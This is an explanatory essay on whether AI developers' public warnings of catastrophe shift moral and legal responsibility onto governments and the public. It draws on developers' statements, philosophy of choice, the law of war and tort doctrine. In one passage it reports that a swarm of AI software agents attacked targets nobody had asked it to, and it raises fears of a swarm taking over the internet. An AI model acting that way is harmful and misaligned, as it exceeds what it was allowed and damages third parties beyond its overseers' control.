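# Whether publicly warning of AI risk shifts responsibility onto regulators and the public

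## What have AI developers warned of, and what could it mean for responsibility to shift?

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have publicly warned that the technology could cause a catastrophe, and some of their leaders and researchers have named human extinction as a possible outcome. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Their leaders have asked governments for some form of oversight, and the companies have continued to build more capable systems.

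When developers warn that AI is dangerous but keep building it, they raise an ethical and legal question about who is responsible for any harm. Warnings often shift responsibility. A swimmer who reads a sign about a strong current and goes in anyway has less cause for complaint than one who saw no sign. If something similar holds for AI, officials and citizens who heard the developers' warnings and did nothing may be partly responsible for a later disaster, and the developers may be less responsible. Critics of the companies argue instead that a firm that knows its product could kill people and keeps making it is more responsible than one that never saw the danger.

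Here, a *warning* is a developer's public statement that its technology, or its field's, could cause a catastrophe. A *call for regulation* is a developer's public request that government impose binding rules on it and its rivals. *Candour* is the practice of giving warnings, whether or not the developer also calls for regulation.

### The record from 2015 to November 2026

The oldest remark still commonly quoted dates from 2015, when Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, helped to found the company. He said AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. He made no request with this prediction.

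In May 2023, within six months of releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI called for international oversight of future AI systems far more capable than human experts. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) cited "the possibility of existential risk", meaning a risk to humanity's survival or its whole future. OpenAI proposed an authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. The authority could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment, but only for projects above a high threshold of capability or computing power. Models below the threshold would need no licence.

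Eight days later the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. Altman signed it, as did Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". It did not propose a law or an agency, or specify who should reduce the risk, so it is equally consistent with the view that developers should act and the view that governments should.

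In 2025, according to CBS News, Amodei suggested a 25% chance that the development of AI could lead to disastrous outcomes. Anthropic's requests of government that year were mild by comparison. The company supported transparency laws in California and New York, under which developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Amodei later explained this approach in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, saying that nobody had yet known what form the risks would take, so early legislation might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. By the time of the essay, June 2026, he thought the risks were "clearly here" and asked for rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety in the United States. Outside experts would have to test powerful models for four dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss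 of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three), and the government could block a model that failed.

In a July 2026 essay, Hassabis asked for a standards body within the US government, similar to the one that supervises American stockbrokers, to evaluate the leading developers' models before and after release. The blogger thezvi, in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, praised him for conveying how large the change would be but complained that he would not name the downside risks. The essay therefore calls for regulation with only a faint warning.

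In September 2026 the warnings reached a much wider public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as The Indian Express reported. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at the company, agreed and estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Neither man was speaking for Anthropic. A company spokesperson talked that week about testing models for dangerous capabilities and working with the industry on the pace of releases. Coxon's and Hubinger's statements are good evidence of what some people inside a developer believe, but weaker evidence of what the developer itself has told the public, although Hubinger did write "we".

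Amodei, speaking for himself and for Anthropic on 12 September, gave two reasons for alarm in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. "We must slow the pace," he wrote. He announced that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, and he asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies, to support coordination between competitors where the law makes it difficult, and to attempt coordination with authoritarian states. Altman agreed the same day, as did Elon Musk,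 who leads the rival developer xAI. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) quoted Musk as adding that he had been "sounding the alarm on AI for a long time".

On Monday 30 November, exactly four years after ChatGPT's release, the three companies' leaders spoke within hours of one another. They differed considerably in what they asked of government.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called the present a "most treacherous stretch of the journey" and outlined legislation. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, listed its main parts: mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, embedded evaluators, a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one, and government authority to block training or release.

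OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, warned that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". It proposed limiting how far AI may exceed people and having developers prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each new threshold of capability. It is addressed to the other laboratories, mentions no law and asks nothing of governments.

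Hassabis endorsed a call that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, had made that day for a global agreement on keeping AI under human control. He wrote that he looked forward to "working with governments to get this balance right". Burnham wanted the G20 group of large economies to settle the agreement in 2027. Its principles include transparency and independent verification of how companies develop AI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

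### Warning, asking for rules, and telling investors

Some of these statements warned of danger or asked for regulation but did not do both, and the difference matters to any argument that responsibility has shifted. Altman's 2015 remark was a forecast, with no suggestion of what to do about it. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei told legislators what to enact and which dangers to enact it against. If failing to act on a warning can make someone responsible, that case is far easier to make against a legislator who received a statement like Amodei's.

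OpenAI's November text falls in between. Read strictly, it is a warning joined to a proposal for shared industry standards, not a call for regulation. The company has called for regulation at other times, as in September, when it pressed for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States. Judging what OpenAI has asked for therefore requires reading more than one document, and the answer may differ from month to month.

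Disclosure to investors is a third kind of act. Securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to tell buyers about risks that could affect the shares' value. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that Anthropic has begun this process with a confidential draft of its share prospectus. Such disclosure helps investors decide on a price and helps the company answer later complaints that it hid something. Investors can protect their money by not buying, but that doesn't protect them from a catastrophe. A company can disclose a risk honestly in a prospectus without asking regulators for anything or giving the public a warning they could use.

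### Three senses of responsibility

"Responsibility" covers at least three different things, and an argument that shifts one of them may leave the other two where they were.

- *Duty to prevent* looks forward. It concerns who must act so that the harm does not happen.
- *Blameworthiness* looks back. It concerns how far someone deserves moral criticism for what they did or failed to do.
- *Liability* is a matter of law: who must pay for a harm, or whom a court can order to stop.

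Suppose a landlord smells gas in the basement of his block of flats and finds a cracked pipe. He warns the tenants and the city's safety inspector, but he leaves the gas on because shutting off the heating would cost him a week of refunds.

The landlord's messages give more people a duty to prevent harm. The inspector, who knew nothing an hour earlier, now ought to come. The tenants ought not to light their stoves, and those with small children ought to get them out. The landlord's own duty is unchanged, because the valve is in his basement and he has the key.

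Suppose the inspector never comes and the building explodes. The inspector is to blame for staying away, but the landlord is still to blame for the open valve, and it would be strange for him to use the inspector's failure to excuse his own. Unlike a silent landlord, he can say in his defence that he gave people a chance to leave. But he plainly knew of the danger, so he can't plead ignorance. How these two effects balance is a hard question, and it comes up again later for AI developers.

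Liability depends on local law and on who was hurt. A court might ask whether a tenant who read the email and stayed had accepted the danger, but it could hardly ask that about a passer-by. Telling someone that the pipes leak does not end the landlord's legal duty to maintain them.

So the telephone call changed who ought to act, but it didn't change the landlord's blame for the open valve or his obligations as an owner. Someone can also be responsible for paying for damage without being to blame for it. If the landlord is insured, for example, his insurer may pay.

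The landlord's case is simpler than AI in one important way, because the danger ends when the landlord turns the valve. Amodei stresses that he works in "a world with a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", so if one developer stops, the danger from its rivals remains. That is a reason to think governments have work that no single company can do, but it doesn't show that a company has less duty to address the danger from its own AI.

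### Transfer, sharing, or something worse for the developer

In a *transfer*, one party's responsibility falls as another's rises, whereas in *sharing*, the second party gains responsibility and the first party keeps all of its own.

The idea that responsibility can be transferred gets much of its appeal from the way courts divide damages. Damages are a fixed sum, so when a court divides them according to fault, a larger share for one party means a smaller share for another. Blame has no fixed total. If two lifeguards watch a swimmer drown, each is fully to blame, and neither is less guilty because the other also failed to act. Duties are somewhere in between. The first lifeguard must still watch the water when a second is present, but may reasonably stay on the beach once the second has reached the swimmer. The duty has then in effect passed to the second lifeguard because he acted, and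 merely knowing about the swimmer would not have been enough.

Three claims about candour are in competition.

The *transfer claim* is that a developer who warns, and especially one who also asks for rules, passes responsibility to the officials and citizens who could have acted. Its best support is that a single firm can't make the others comply. VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei as saying, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." If only a legislature can bind every developer, it looks responsible when they are not bound.

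The *sharing claim* is that warning others of a risk makes them responsible too, without relieving the developers of any duty. On this view, governments that have heard the warnings now have a duty to look into them, and perhaps to legislate. The landlord's call to the inspector added a responsible party in the same way.

The *aggravation claim* is that warning publicly of a risk makes a developer more blameworthy, because it shows that the developer knew of the risk. A group of nonprofits makes this argument in a lawsuit against five AI companies. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads one of the groups, told CBS News that the executives had warned of catastrophic risks for years and "keep racing to develop" the systems anyway. According to *Product liability*, an editorial in the newspaper DT Next, companies are generally liable when an injured person can show that the company knew, or should have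 known, of a product's danger.

Sharing and aggravation can both be true, and in the landlord's case perhaps both are. Transfer and aggravation contradict each other only if they concern the same sense of responsibility. For example, a legislature could remove a company's legal liability even though its blameworthiness had increased. The question of whether candour shifts responsibility therefore has to be answered separately for each sense, and the answer may differ between a regulator, a customer and a person who has never used an AI system.

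### Has any developer claimed a transfer?

In the statements described above, no developer makes that claim outright. When the leaders address the matter, they come closer to saying that responsibility is shared.

The clearest case is in Amodei's November essay, where he writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on choices made by "the people who build it, and the societies that govern it". Taken literally, this is a claim about whose choices affect the size of the danger. To get from there to a duty, one must add that those whose choices matter ought to choose well. Most readers will assume this without noticing, and apparently Amodei does too. The duty would still fall on developers as well as on societies. In the next paragraph he writes about what safeguards developers put in place, how carefully they train models and whether they will hold back a model when something looks wrong. He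 adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

OpenAI had said something similar years before in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which gave "society and the developers of AGI" the joint task of getting AGI right, meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international authority also said that individual companies must meet "an extremely high standard of acting responsibly". In October 2026 Hassabis similarly warned that worse hacking incidents would come unless more is done "as an industry, as individual companies and governments", according to Daily Sabah's *AI hacks 'early warning shots' if systems not secure, Hassabis says* (2026).

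Two leaders went further and rejected parts of the claim that warnings shift responsibility. On the duty to prevent harm, Altman wrote in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation before giving the public confidence in its conduct, and that competitive pressure should not "justify recklessness", according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. On liability, Amodei opposed any law that would weaken existing tort liability, which lets injured people sue for compensation. "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thought companies should answer for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, with responsibility apportioned by fault. If obeying a safety law would not protect a company from liability,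 asking for one would not either.

OpenAI's November statement is harder to classify. OpenAI wrote that how far AI should exceed human intelligence is a question "that society must answer", and Altman wrote the same day that society "will have to" decide soon. This hands society a decision but not, strictly, blame or liability, and the statement also asks every leading laboratory to commit never to build superintelligence in a way that surrenders human control. But it doesn't specify who would answer on society's behalf or what developers should do if no answer comes, and it calls continued building "imperative". The text gives some support to the suspicion that the company is preparing an excuse, but it also fits the view that private firms should not settle such a question alone.

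Some politicians already interpret the warnings as an attempt to shift responsibility. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, summed up the executives' message as "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He objected to proposals that would let the companies cooperate without being subject to antitrust law and help write their own rules. "Don't blame us" is his interpretation of the executives' motives and doesn't appear in their published statements. The DT Next editorial makes a related complaint, that companies disclaim responsibility when they describe their programs as autonomous. On this view, the companies are shifting blame to the machines, which has little to do with warning governments.

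The closest example of an actual claim that responsibility shifts is a bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), known as SB 3444. It would exempt the developer of a large AI model from liability for "critical harms" if the developer had published a report on its test results and a safety protocol that it followed, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined critical harms as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of property damage, where the model had helped someone make or use a weapon of mass destruction or had itself done something that would be a crime if a human did it. OpenAI backed the bill. Anthropic opposed it, and its head of state government relations told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, that it was a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".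 An OpenAI spokesperson said the approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology.

SB 3444 made release from liability depend on disclosure, which comes close to giving legal force to the idea that a company has done its part once it has told people. But the required documents describe tests, thresholds and precautions, with trade secrets removed, and a developer could publish them without ever stating that its technology might cause a catastrophe. The bill also made no one else liable in the developer's place. It set up no fund and named no other payer, so the people who were hurt would have borne the loss. The exception for recklessness might also have left the more candid companies liable. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and a developer that has publicly announced such a risk will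 struggle to say that it was unaware of it. This was never tested, because the Illinois Senate sent the bill back to committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) status page.

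## When does a warning make the person warned responsible for what follows?

A swimmer who ignores a warning sign seems to have only himself to blame. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon examined such judgments in *The Significance of Choice* (1988), using the example of a town that has to move hazardous waste. The example is a good test for AI because the town's officials, like AI developers, create a danger and warn people about it.

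### The town and its residents

The waste lies in an illegal dump near people's homes and will eventually seep into the water supply if the officials leave it there. Digging it up will release chemicals that can damage the lungs of anyone unusually sensitive to them, though people who stay indoors and away from the site will be safe. The officials pick a remote disposal site, put high fences and warning signs around both places, wet the material down, carry it in covered trucks and work when few people are about. They also tell everyone to stay indoors.

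A few residents suffer lung damage anyway. One man never hears about the danger, despite the newspaper stories, mailings, broadcasts and sound trucks, and goes out for his usual walk. A woman hears the warnings but doesn't take them seriously, so she sneaks past the guards and climbs the fence to watch. Scanlon stipulates that the officials did all they reasonably could, so neither has a complaint, but the reasons look different. The man has none because there is a limit to what officials must spend on reaching every resident, while the woman seems to have none because she knew about the danger and went anyway.

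A *complaint* here is a claim that other people should have done more to prevent the harm. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon calls someone without a complaint "substantively responsible" for what happened to her. A person can be responsible in this sense without being blameworthy. Scanlon imagines another woman, who weighs the risk carefully and decides that, at her age, an outdoor project matters more to her than avoiding it. She has made no mistake, but she is as responsible for her injury as the woman on the fence. A person without a complaint can still have other claims on people. Stemplowska points out in *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis* that the woman on the fence might still have a claim to medical care.

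### Forfeiture, or a good enough chance

Scanlon considers two explanations of why the woman on the fence can't complain. One is the *forfeiture view*, on which she gave up her right to complain by knowingly passing up a safe option. The legal maxim *volenti non fit iniuria*, roughly "the willing suffer no wrong", expresses the same idea and underlies the tort defence of assumption of risk.

On the *value-of-choice view*, which Scanlon prefers, her decision matters less than the position the officials had put her in. People often have good reason to want what happens to them to depend on their choices. A diner wants to order from the menu because she knows what she likes. Nobody wants the opportunity to inhale toxic dust, so having a choice helps a resident only by making injury less likely. The warning is therefore one safety measure among several, like the fences and the covered trucks.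 If the measures together put a resident in a good enough position, she has no complaint about what follows, whether or not she decided to take the risk.

Scanlon supports this with the example of a man who hears the warning, forgets it, and is exercising in his yard when the trucks go by. He never decided to take a risk, so he can't have given up a right by doing so. Yet he seems to be in the same position as the woman on the fence, because the officials gave both of them a good chance to stay safe.

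Scanlon also argues that because people often choose badly, sometimes even when they know it, it is reasonable for them to want some protection from their own choices. The forfeiture view gives that wish too little weight, because it discounts any injury that the victim could have avoided. He also suspects that choice looks more important than it is because it comes last. By the time the woman reaches the fence, the officials have already taken their precautions and only her decision remains. But her decision has its effect only because the precautions are in place.

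He accepts that people sometimes forfeit rights, as when someone who commits a crime gives up the right not to suffer the legal penalty. In his view this forfeiture results from a justified system of criminal law and can't be part of what justifies it. The same reasoning would apply to AI. A legislature could decide that victims lose their claims once a developer has published a warning, but that law would still need a justification, and the warning would not provide one.

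### Objections from Voorhoeve and others

Voorhoeve, in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, thinks both views are wrong. He asks the officials to choose between two policies before anyone gets hurt. They can send everyone a plain warning, but it will arouse the interest of one resident, Curious, and she will visit the site. Or they can pay for vivid images that would keep even Curious at home, but they can't afford to reach everyone, and a man called Walker will go for his stroll without having heard of the danger. The harm would be equally severe and permanent in either case. Voorhoeve expects most people to choose the plain warning, because Curious could avoid the harm and Walker couldn't.

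He argues that the value-of-choice view can't explain this preference. If a warning is valuable only because it makes injury less likely, the plain warning was worth nothing to Curious, who would have been safer without it. Scanlon answered in his 1998 book that the value of a warning depends on what people in general have reason to want. Voorhoeve replies that officials routinely gather information about how populations respond to warnings and may use it, as governments do when they put graphic pictures on cigarette packets. Chau (2024) notes in *Commentary on "Responsibility for Health and the Value of Choice"* that Williams (2006) raised a similar point in *Liberty, liability and contractualism*.

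Voorhoeve also thinks that the forgetful man doesn't undermine the forfeiture view. As Scanlon stated it, the view is that an informed choice is enough to lose a complaint, which leaves open that carelessness is enough too. This defence depends on the wording. Olsaretti (2013), in *Scanlon on Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, describes the view as allowing others to leave people with certain burdens if and only if those people actively chose them, and the forgetful man is a counterexample to that version.

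Voorhoeve's reason for rejecting the forfeiture view matters a good deal for AI. Suppose the officials can excavate under a cover, so that exposure causes only a week's cough. The cover costs so much that they can no longer warn everyone. Walker will get the cough, and Curious will stay at home because there is nothing to see. The forfeiture view favours leaving the excavation uncovered and warning everybody. Curious would then go to look despite the warning and couldn't complain about her ruined lungs, whereas Walker could complain about his cough if the officials used the cover. Voorhoeve thinks they should buy the cover. He would judge the situation of people who are informed and able to choose by the quality of their opportunities, including how strongly they are tempted to choose badly. Where someone couldn't reasonably have avoided the harm, he looks only at what happens to them.

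Stemplowska doubts that even Curious is responsible for her injury. People like Curious do exist. In February 2010, after television and radio had warned of a tsunami from Chile, hundreds of people waited for it on Sydney's beaches, and some swam out to meet it. Scanlon has compared a warning to a vaccine that works for 95% of people when nobody can tell in advance whom it will fail. Everyone who gets the vaccine receives some protection, even those who later catch the disease. Stemplowska answers that we often can tell who will ignore a warning, and that telling a two-year-old not to eat a poisoned biscuit doesn't protect her. In Curious's case, the warning even triggers the injury, so Stemplowska thinks the right comparison is a vaccine that always prevents the disease but drives 5% of the people who take it to suicide. According to Chau, Scanlon has defended his analogy by distinguishing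 natural chances from ones that people introduce, and has conceded that this is controversial.

All these disputes are about someone who had a safe option and didn't take it. None of these philosophers counts a warning against someone who could not act on it. Scanlon excuses the officials for the uninformed man's injury, but only because of the effort they had made. He also says they left the man worse off than the woman who heard the warning.

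### Applying the conditions to AI

Residents have no valid complaint against the officials because the officials had a good reason for creating the danger and did more to protect residents than just warn them, and because each resident could realistically avoid the harm, without much hardship, by staying indoors for a while.

AI developers can offer a good reason for building powerful AI, which is that their rivals can build it too. If those rivals will go ahead regardless, a careful developer is like the officials, because the waste is already in the ground and someone should handle it safely. But the officials didn't bury the waste, whereas the AI companies are making more of the thing they warn about. A company that builds a more capable model adds to the danger, even if it handles its own models more carefully than its rivals do.

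The cases also differ in who benefits. Scanlon thinks a legitimate policy must be justifiable to every person it affects. The officials can justify the work to each of the town's residents because they all drink the water. But someone who stands to gain little from AI and could be killed by it can ask for a better reason than that a competitor would have built it anyway.

Testing, security, outside evaluators and pauses are the developers' equivalents of fences and covered trucks. How much developers ought to spend on these depends on the danger. Scanlon lets the officials stop when further protection would be inordinately expensive, which happens fairly early when the danger is lung damage to a few sensitive people. Against a 25% chance of disaster, the figure Amodei has suggested, very few precautions would be too expensive, and a long delay might be reasonable to ask for. A developer that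 warns of a catastrophe therefore sets a high standard for its own precautions, whatever it also asks of governments. Voorhoeve's covered excavation supports the same conclusion, because it shows that reducing a severe danger can matter more than telling everyone about it. A developer doesn't usually have to choose between the two, since a public statement costs almost nothing, so it can hardly claim that warning people left too little money for safety.

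The comparison with the town breaks down over whether people can avoid the harm. People can avoid some harms from AI, for example by not relying on a chatbot for medical advice, but they can't avoid the dangers in the developers' gravest warnings. An engineered epidemic would infect people who had never touched a computer, and an AI system beyond human control would threaten even those who had boycotted it. Scanlon describes the excavation as creating an "affected area" that people can no longer enter without danger. If a catastrophe could reach everyone alive, people would be born in the affected area and have no way to leave.

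An option that is costly or reduces a risk only slightly is not a real way out. In *Risk, Responsibility, and Choice*, Hyams (2019) collects examples from other philosophers. A woman stays in a county with rare earthquakes because moving would be expensive. People go without insurance against a terrible illness because the price is unreasonable. A man walks on through a lightning storm when he could have lowered his risk by lying down. It seems wrong to say that these people lose their claim to help because they didn't take the option they had. Stocking a private bunker against an AI catastrophe is much like lying down in the storm, in that it might lower a person's risk a little.

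Hyams thinks philosophers have not justified the rule that people are responsible for declining an option only if it was reasonable. He examines three possible justifications and rejects them all. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't help AI developers, because he defines authoring an outcome as causing it through an exercise of one's own agency. A bystander who has neither bought nor used an AI system doesn't meet that condition unless failing to stop other people counts as causing what they do, which is close to the idea of tacit consent.

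A developer could better argue that AI will bring benefits large enough to justify a risk nobody can escape. Stemplowska describes similar cases, in which people have no complaint even though nobody gave them a chance to avoid the harm. Officials in a war-torn country too poor for fences or leaflets, for example, might simply have to move the waste as soon as possible. Perhaps AI's benefits will be large enough, but this argument doesn't depend on the warning, so a company that had never warned anyone could make it equally well.

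Holding the public responsible is more plausible if the public acts as a group. No individual can avoid an AI catastrophe, but a country with strict laws might reduce the danger, and several countries with a treaty might reduce it further. But the individuals who would suffer the harm don't control that choice. A voter has one vote among millions. Children have none, and neither do foreigners whose own governments have no power over the companies. Such a person is like a resident of Scanlon's town who could stay safe only by persuading most of her neighbours to stay indoors too. If they refused, it would be strange to tell her that she had had a chance to avoid the harm.

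### Warnings to civilians in war

Armies also warn people about dangers that the armies themselves create, and the law governs how they must treat those who stay. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires "effective advance warning" of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. The attacker must also do everything feasible to check that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if that harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The article also states that nothing in it authorises attacks on civilians.

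The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and interprets these rules, holds that civilians who stay after a warning keep their protection. The attacker may not target them and must still count them when weighing the expected harm. Under the treaty, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and staying at home doesn't count.

The main disagreement is over civilians who deliberately stay to shield a military target. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities, voluntary human shields generally remain protected unless they physically obstruct military operations. In a 2006 case about targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court had instead considered that civilians who freely act as shields do take a direct part. The American legal scholar Michael Schmitt has argued similarly. Even on this view, civilians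 lose protection because they chose to help one side, so staying after hearing a warning would not be enough.

The law of war rightly demands more of attackers than Scanlon demands of the town's officials. People who stay in a war zone are often too old, ill or poor to leave, or have nowhere safer to go. And if a leaflet could remove a town's protection, an army could free itself to bomb almost anywhere by printing enough leaflets. A company that could pass on its responsibility by publishing essays would have a similar incentive. The comparison isn't exact, since an attacker means to destroy something and a developer hopes that nothing will go wrong. But civilians who receive a warning can sometimes leave, and the law protects them if they don't. People who face an AI catastrophe can't leave at all, so having heard a warning is an even weaker reason for them to lose their claims.

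### What a warning can still do

Warnings are useful even to people who can't avoid the danger. A hospital warned that AI may soon make cyberattacks easier can repair its software and keep offline copies of its records. A health agency can stockpile protective equipment. Voters can question candidates, and protesters can pressure companies as well as governments. People can also go to court before any disaster happens, as the nonprofits suing five AI companies have done.

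Most of these responses need a fairly detailed warning. The one-sentence statement of 2023 gave ordinary readers little to act on, whereas Amodei's essay of June 2026 gave legislators a starting point. People also need time to respond. Scanlon lists lack of time to consider the alternatives, along with ignorance of them and fear, among the things that make a choice less valuable to the person who has it. The six to twelve months in Amodei's September warning is less than many legislatures take to pass a law.

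A warning can also make things worse. Curious went to the site because the leaflet made her curious, and a public statement that AI may soon be extraordinarily powerful could similarly attract investors, rival firms and governments. Curious harms only herself, but a new entrant to the race to build AI adds to the danger for everyone. It is hard to show how often this has happened, because rivals have other reasons to build. Still, a developer that wants credit for protecting people with its warnings should also take some responsibility for any competitors those warnings encourage.

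Unlike residents, officials who hear a warning are like a guard at the excavation site who learns that there is a hole in the fence. She now has a duty to the people who might wander through it, because she can do something about it, though nobody would say that she had accepted the risk of lung damage. In *Harmful Choices* (2013), Stemplowska argues that having a choice matters because it puts a person in a position to treat others as they are due, or to fail to. A legislator who receives a specific and credible warning, and has the power to act on it, is in that position. If she does nothing, the people she failed have a complaint against her, and they keep the one they already had against the developer because they have done nothing to lose it.

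## Do legal notice and assumption of risk cover warnings about AI?

A developer that wanted to rely on its warnings in court could draw on two legal ideas. *Notice* is information about a danger, given so that the recipient can act on it. *Assumption of risk* is the defence that an injured person knew of a danger and freely chose to face it.

Notice mostly adds to the duties of whoever receives it. In New York City, people who trip on broken pavement usually can't recover damages from the city unless someone had already reported the defect in writing. In the 1980s, trial lawyers set up an organisation to survey the pavements and send the city maps of the defects, so that it couldn't claim it hadn't been told. The maps exposed the city to liability because it was responsible for the pavements, but they didn't protect a contractor who had dug a hole and left it open. A developer that warns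 a government about AI is more like the contractor than the lawyers, because it is still creating the risk it reports.

To reduce its own liability, a developer would need to show that the people it warned had assumed the risk.

### What a defendant has to prove

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of judge-made law, doesn't bind American courts, but many follow it. Under § 496A (1965), a person who voluntarily assumes a risk arising from someone else's negligent or reckless conduct cannot recover damages for the resulting harm. A reckless defendant can use this defence, but cannot rely on the victim's ordinary carelessness. If the public had assumed the risk of AI, a developer could avoid liability even for conduct that a court considered reckless.

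The commentary to the section notes that judges have used "assumption of risk" in at least four senses. Someone may expressly agree to take her chances, as a skydiver does by signing a waiver. She may knowingly enter a relationship that involves the risk, like a spectator at a baseball game, who accepts that the players won't take precautions to keep the ball away from her. She may carry on despite someone else's negligence, like an independent contractor who keeps using a faulty machine after its supplier has failed to repair it. Or she may take an unreasonable chance, like someone who runs into a burning building to save a hat.

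The next six sections of the Restatement set the conditions. Under Section 496B, people can give up a claim by express agreement, unless the agreement is contrary to public policy. California's Supreme Court applied that kind of limit in 1963 to a release that a hospital required patients to sign before admission. The court refused to enforce it because sick people are in no position to bargain.

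Under Section 496C, an injured person implicitly accepted a risk only if she fully understood it and voluntarily entered or stayed within its reach, in circumstances that show she was willing to accept it. Section 496D adds that she must have known of the risk at the time and appreciated that it was unreasonable. Courts ask what this particular person knew and understood, whereas for contributory negligence they ask what a reasonable person would have known.

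Under section 496E, a plaintiff's acceptance of a risk isn't voluntary if the defendant's wrongdoing left her no reasonable way to avoid the harm or to exercise a right. Section 496F bars the defence where it would defeat a safety statute meant to put the whole responsibility on the defendant. Section 496G requires the defendant to prove the defence.

The Restatement illustrates the knowledge requirement with a man who recklessly sets off fireworks in a public place. A rocket injures two bystanders, one who knew the danger and came closer to enjoy the show, and another who should have noticed the danger but didn't. The first cannot recover because she assumed the risk, but the second can, despite being careless. Publishing a warning does not establish this defence, because the developer would have to prove that the person it injured had received the warning and understood it.

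Many courts have since narrowed the defence or stopped using its name. New Jersey's Supreme Court wrote in 1963 that the term was so apt to confuse that it was "better banished from the scene". In *Reflections on Assumption of Risk* (2002), the legal scholar Kenneth Simons describes a modern view that courts could replace it with contractual waiver, the absence of a duty, the absence of a breach, and contributory negligence. California has largely done so. In *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), a case about a touch football injury, its Supreme Court kept a complete defence for risks that the defendant had no duty to remove, such as ordinary collisions in a sport. If the defendant breached a duty, the plaintiff can still recover, but a jury may reduce her damages because she knowingly faced the danger. Under that rule, even a perfect warning to a willing user might only reduce the damages a negligent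 developer owes.

### Knowing about a danger and agreeing to it

In *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co.* (1929), New York's highest court set aside a jury verdict for James Murphy, who had broken his kneecap on a Coney Island ride called the Flopper. The ride was a moving belt that ran up a slope and threw people off their feet. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that people who take part in a sport accept its obvious and necessary dangers, and that "the timorous may stay at home". He pointed out that other visitors were already tumbling about on the belt when Murphy chose to join them.

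Cardozo also said he would have decided differently if the ride's dangers had been hidden, or so serious that visitors would be justified in believing that someone had taken precautions against them. The second exception fits AI rather well. A person who hears that a product might kill everyone, and then sees it on sale, could reasonably assume that somebody in authority had checked it first. The graver the warning, the more natural this belief is, at least for people who don't follow AI policy.

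In *Smith v Baker* (1891), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered the case of a man who drilled rock for a railway contractor while a crane swung stones above him, often without warning. Smith knew that a stone might fall, and he kept working there for months until one fell and injured him. The contractor relied on the maxim that the willing suffer no wrong. A majority of the judges held that knowing about a risk does not amount to being willing to run it, and Lord Halsbury thought the contractor had to show that Smith had consented to the particular thing that injured him. Lord Bramwell dissented, arguing that a man who takes dangerous work for wages he finds sufficient has already been paid for the risk and can't claim compensation as well.

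Murphy rode the Flopper for fun, the danger was part of its appeal, and he would have lost nothing by leaving. Smith needed his wages, and the danger he faced was unrelated to his work drilling rock. A shout before each lift would have reduced it. The Restatement's example of the contractor with a faulty machine is closer to Bramwell's view, because that contractor loses his claim even if it was reasonable for him to carry on. Employees have generally done better, since many American states have passed laws that stop employers from using the assumption of risk defence against them.

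Hundreds of millions of people choose to use chatbots, much as Murphy chose to ride the Flopper, so developers can fairly argue that users accept the dangers they can see for themselves, such as wrong answers. The argument is poor for an engineered epidemic, because using a chatbot does not mean accepting that risk. Even Smith is too favourable a comparison for developers there, because he had at least taken a job beside the crane.

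### Warnings and unsafe designs

Product liability law, which covers injuries from defective goods, has detailed rules about what a warning does. The 1965 Restatement favoured manufacturers. A seller who gave a warning could assume that people would read and heed it, and a product that was safe for anyone who followed the warning was not defective.

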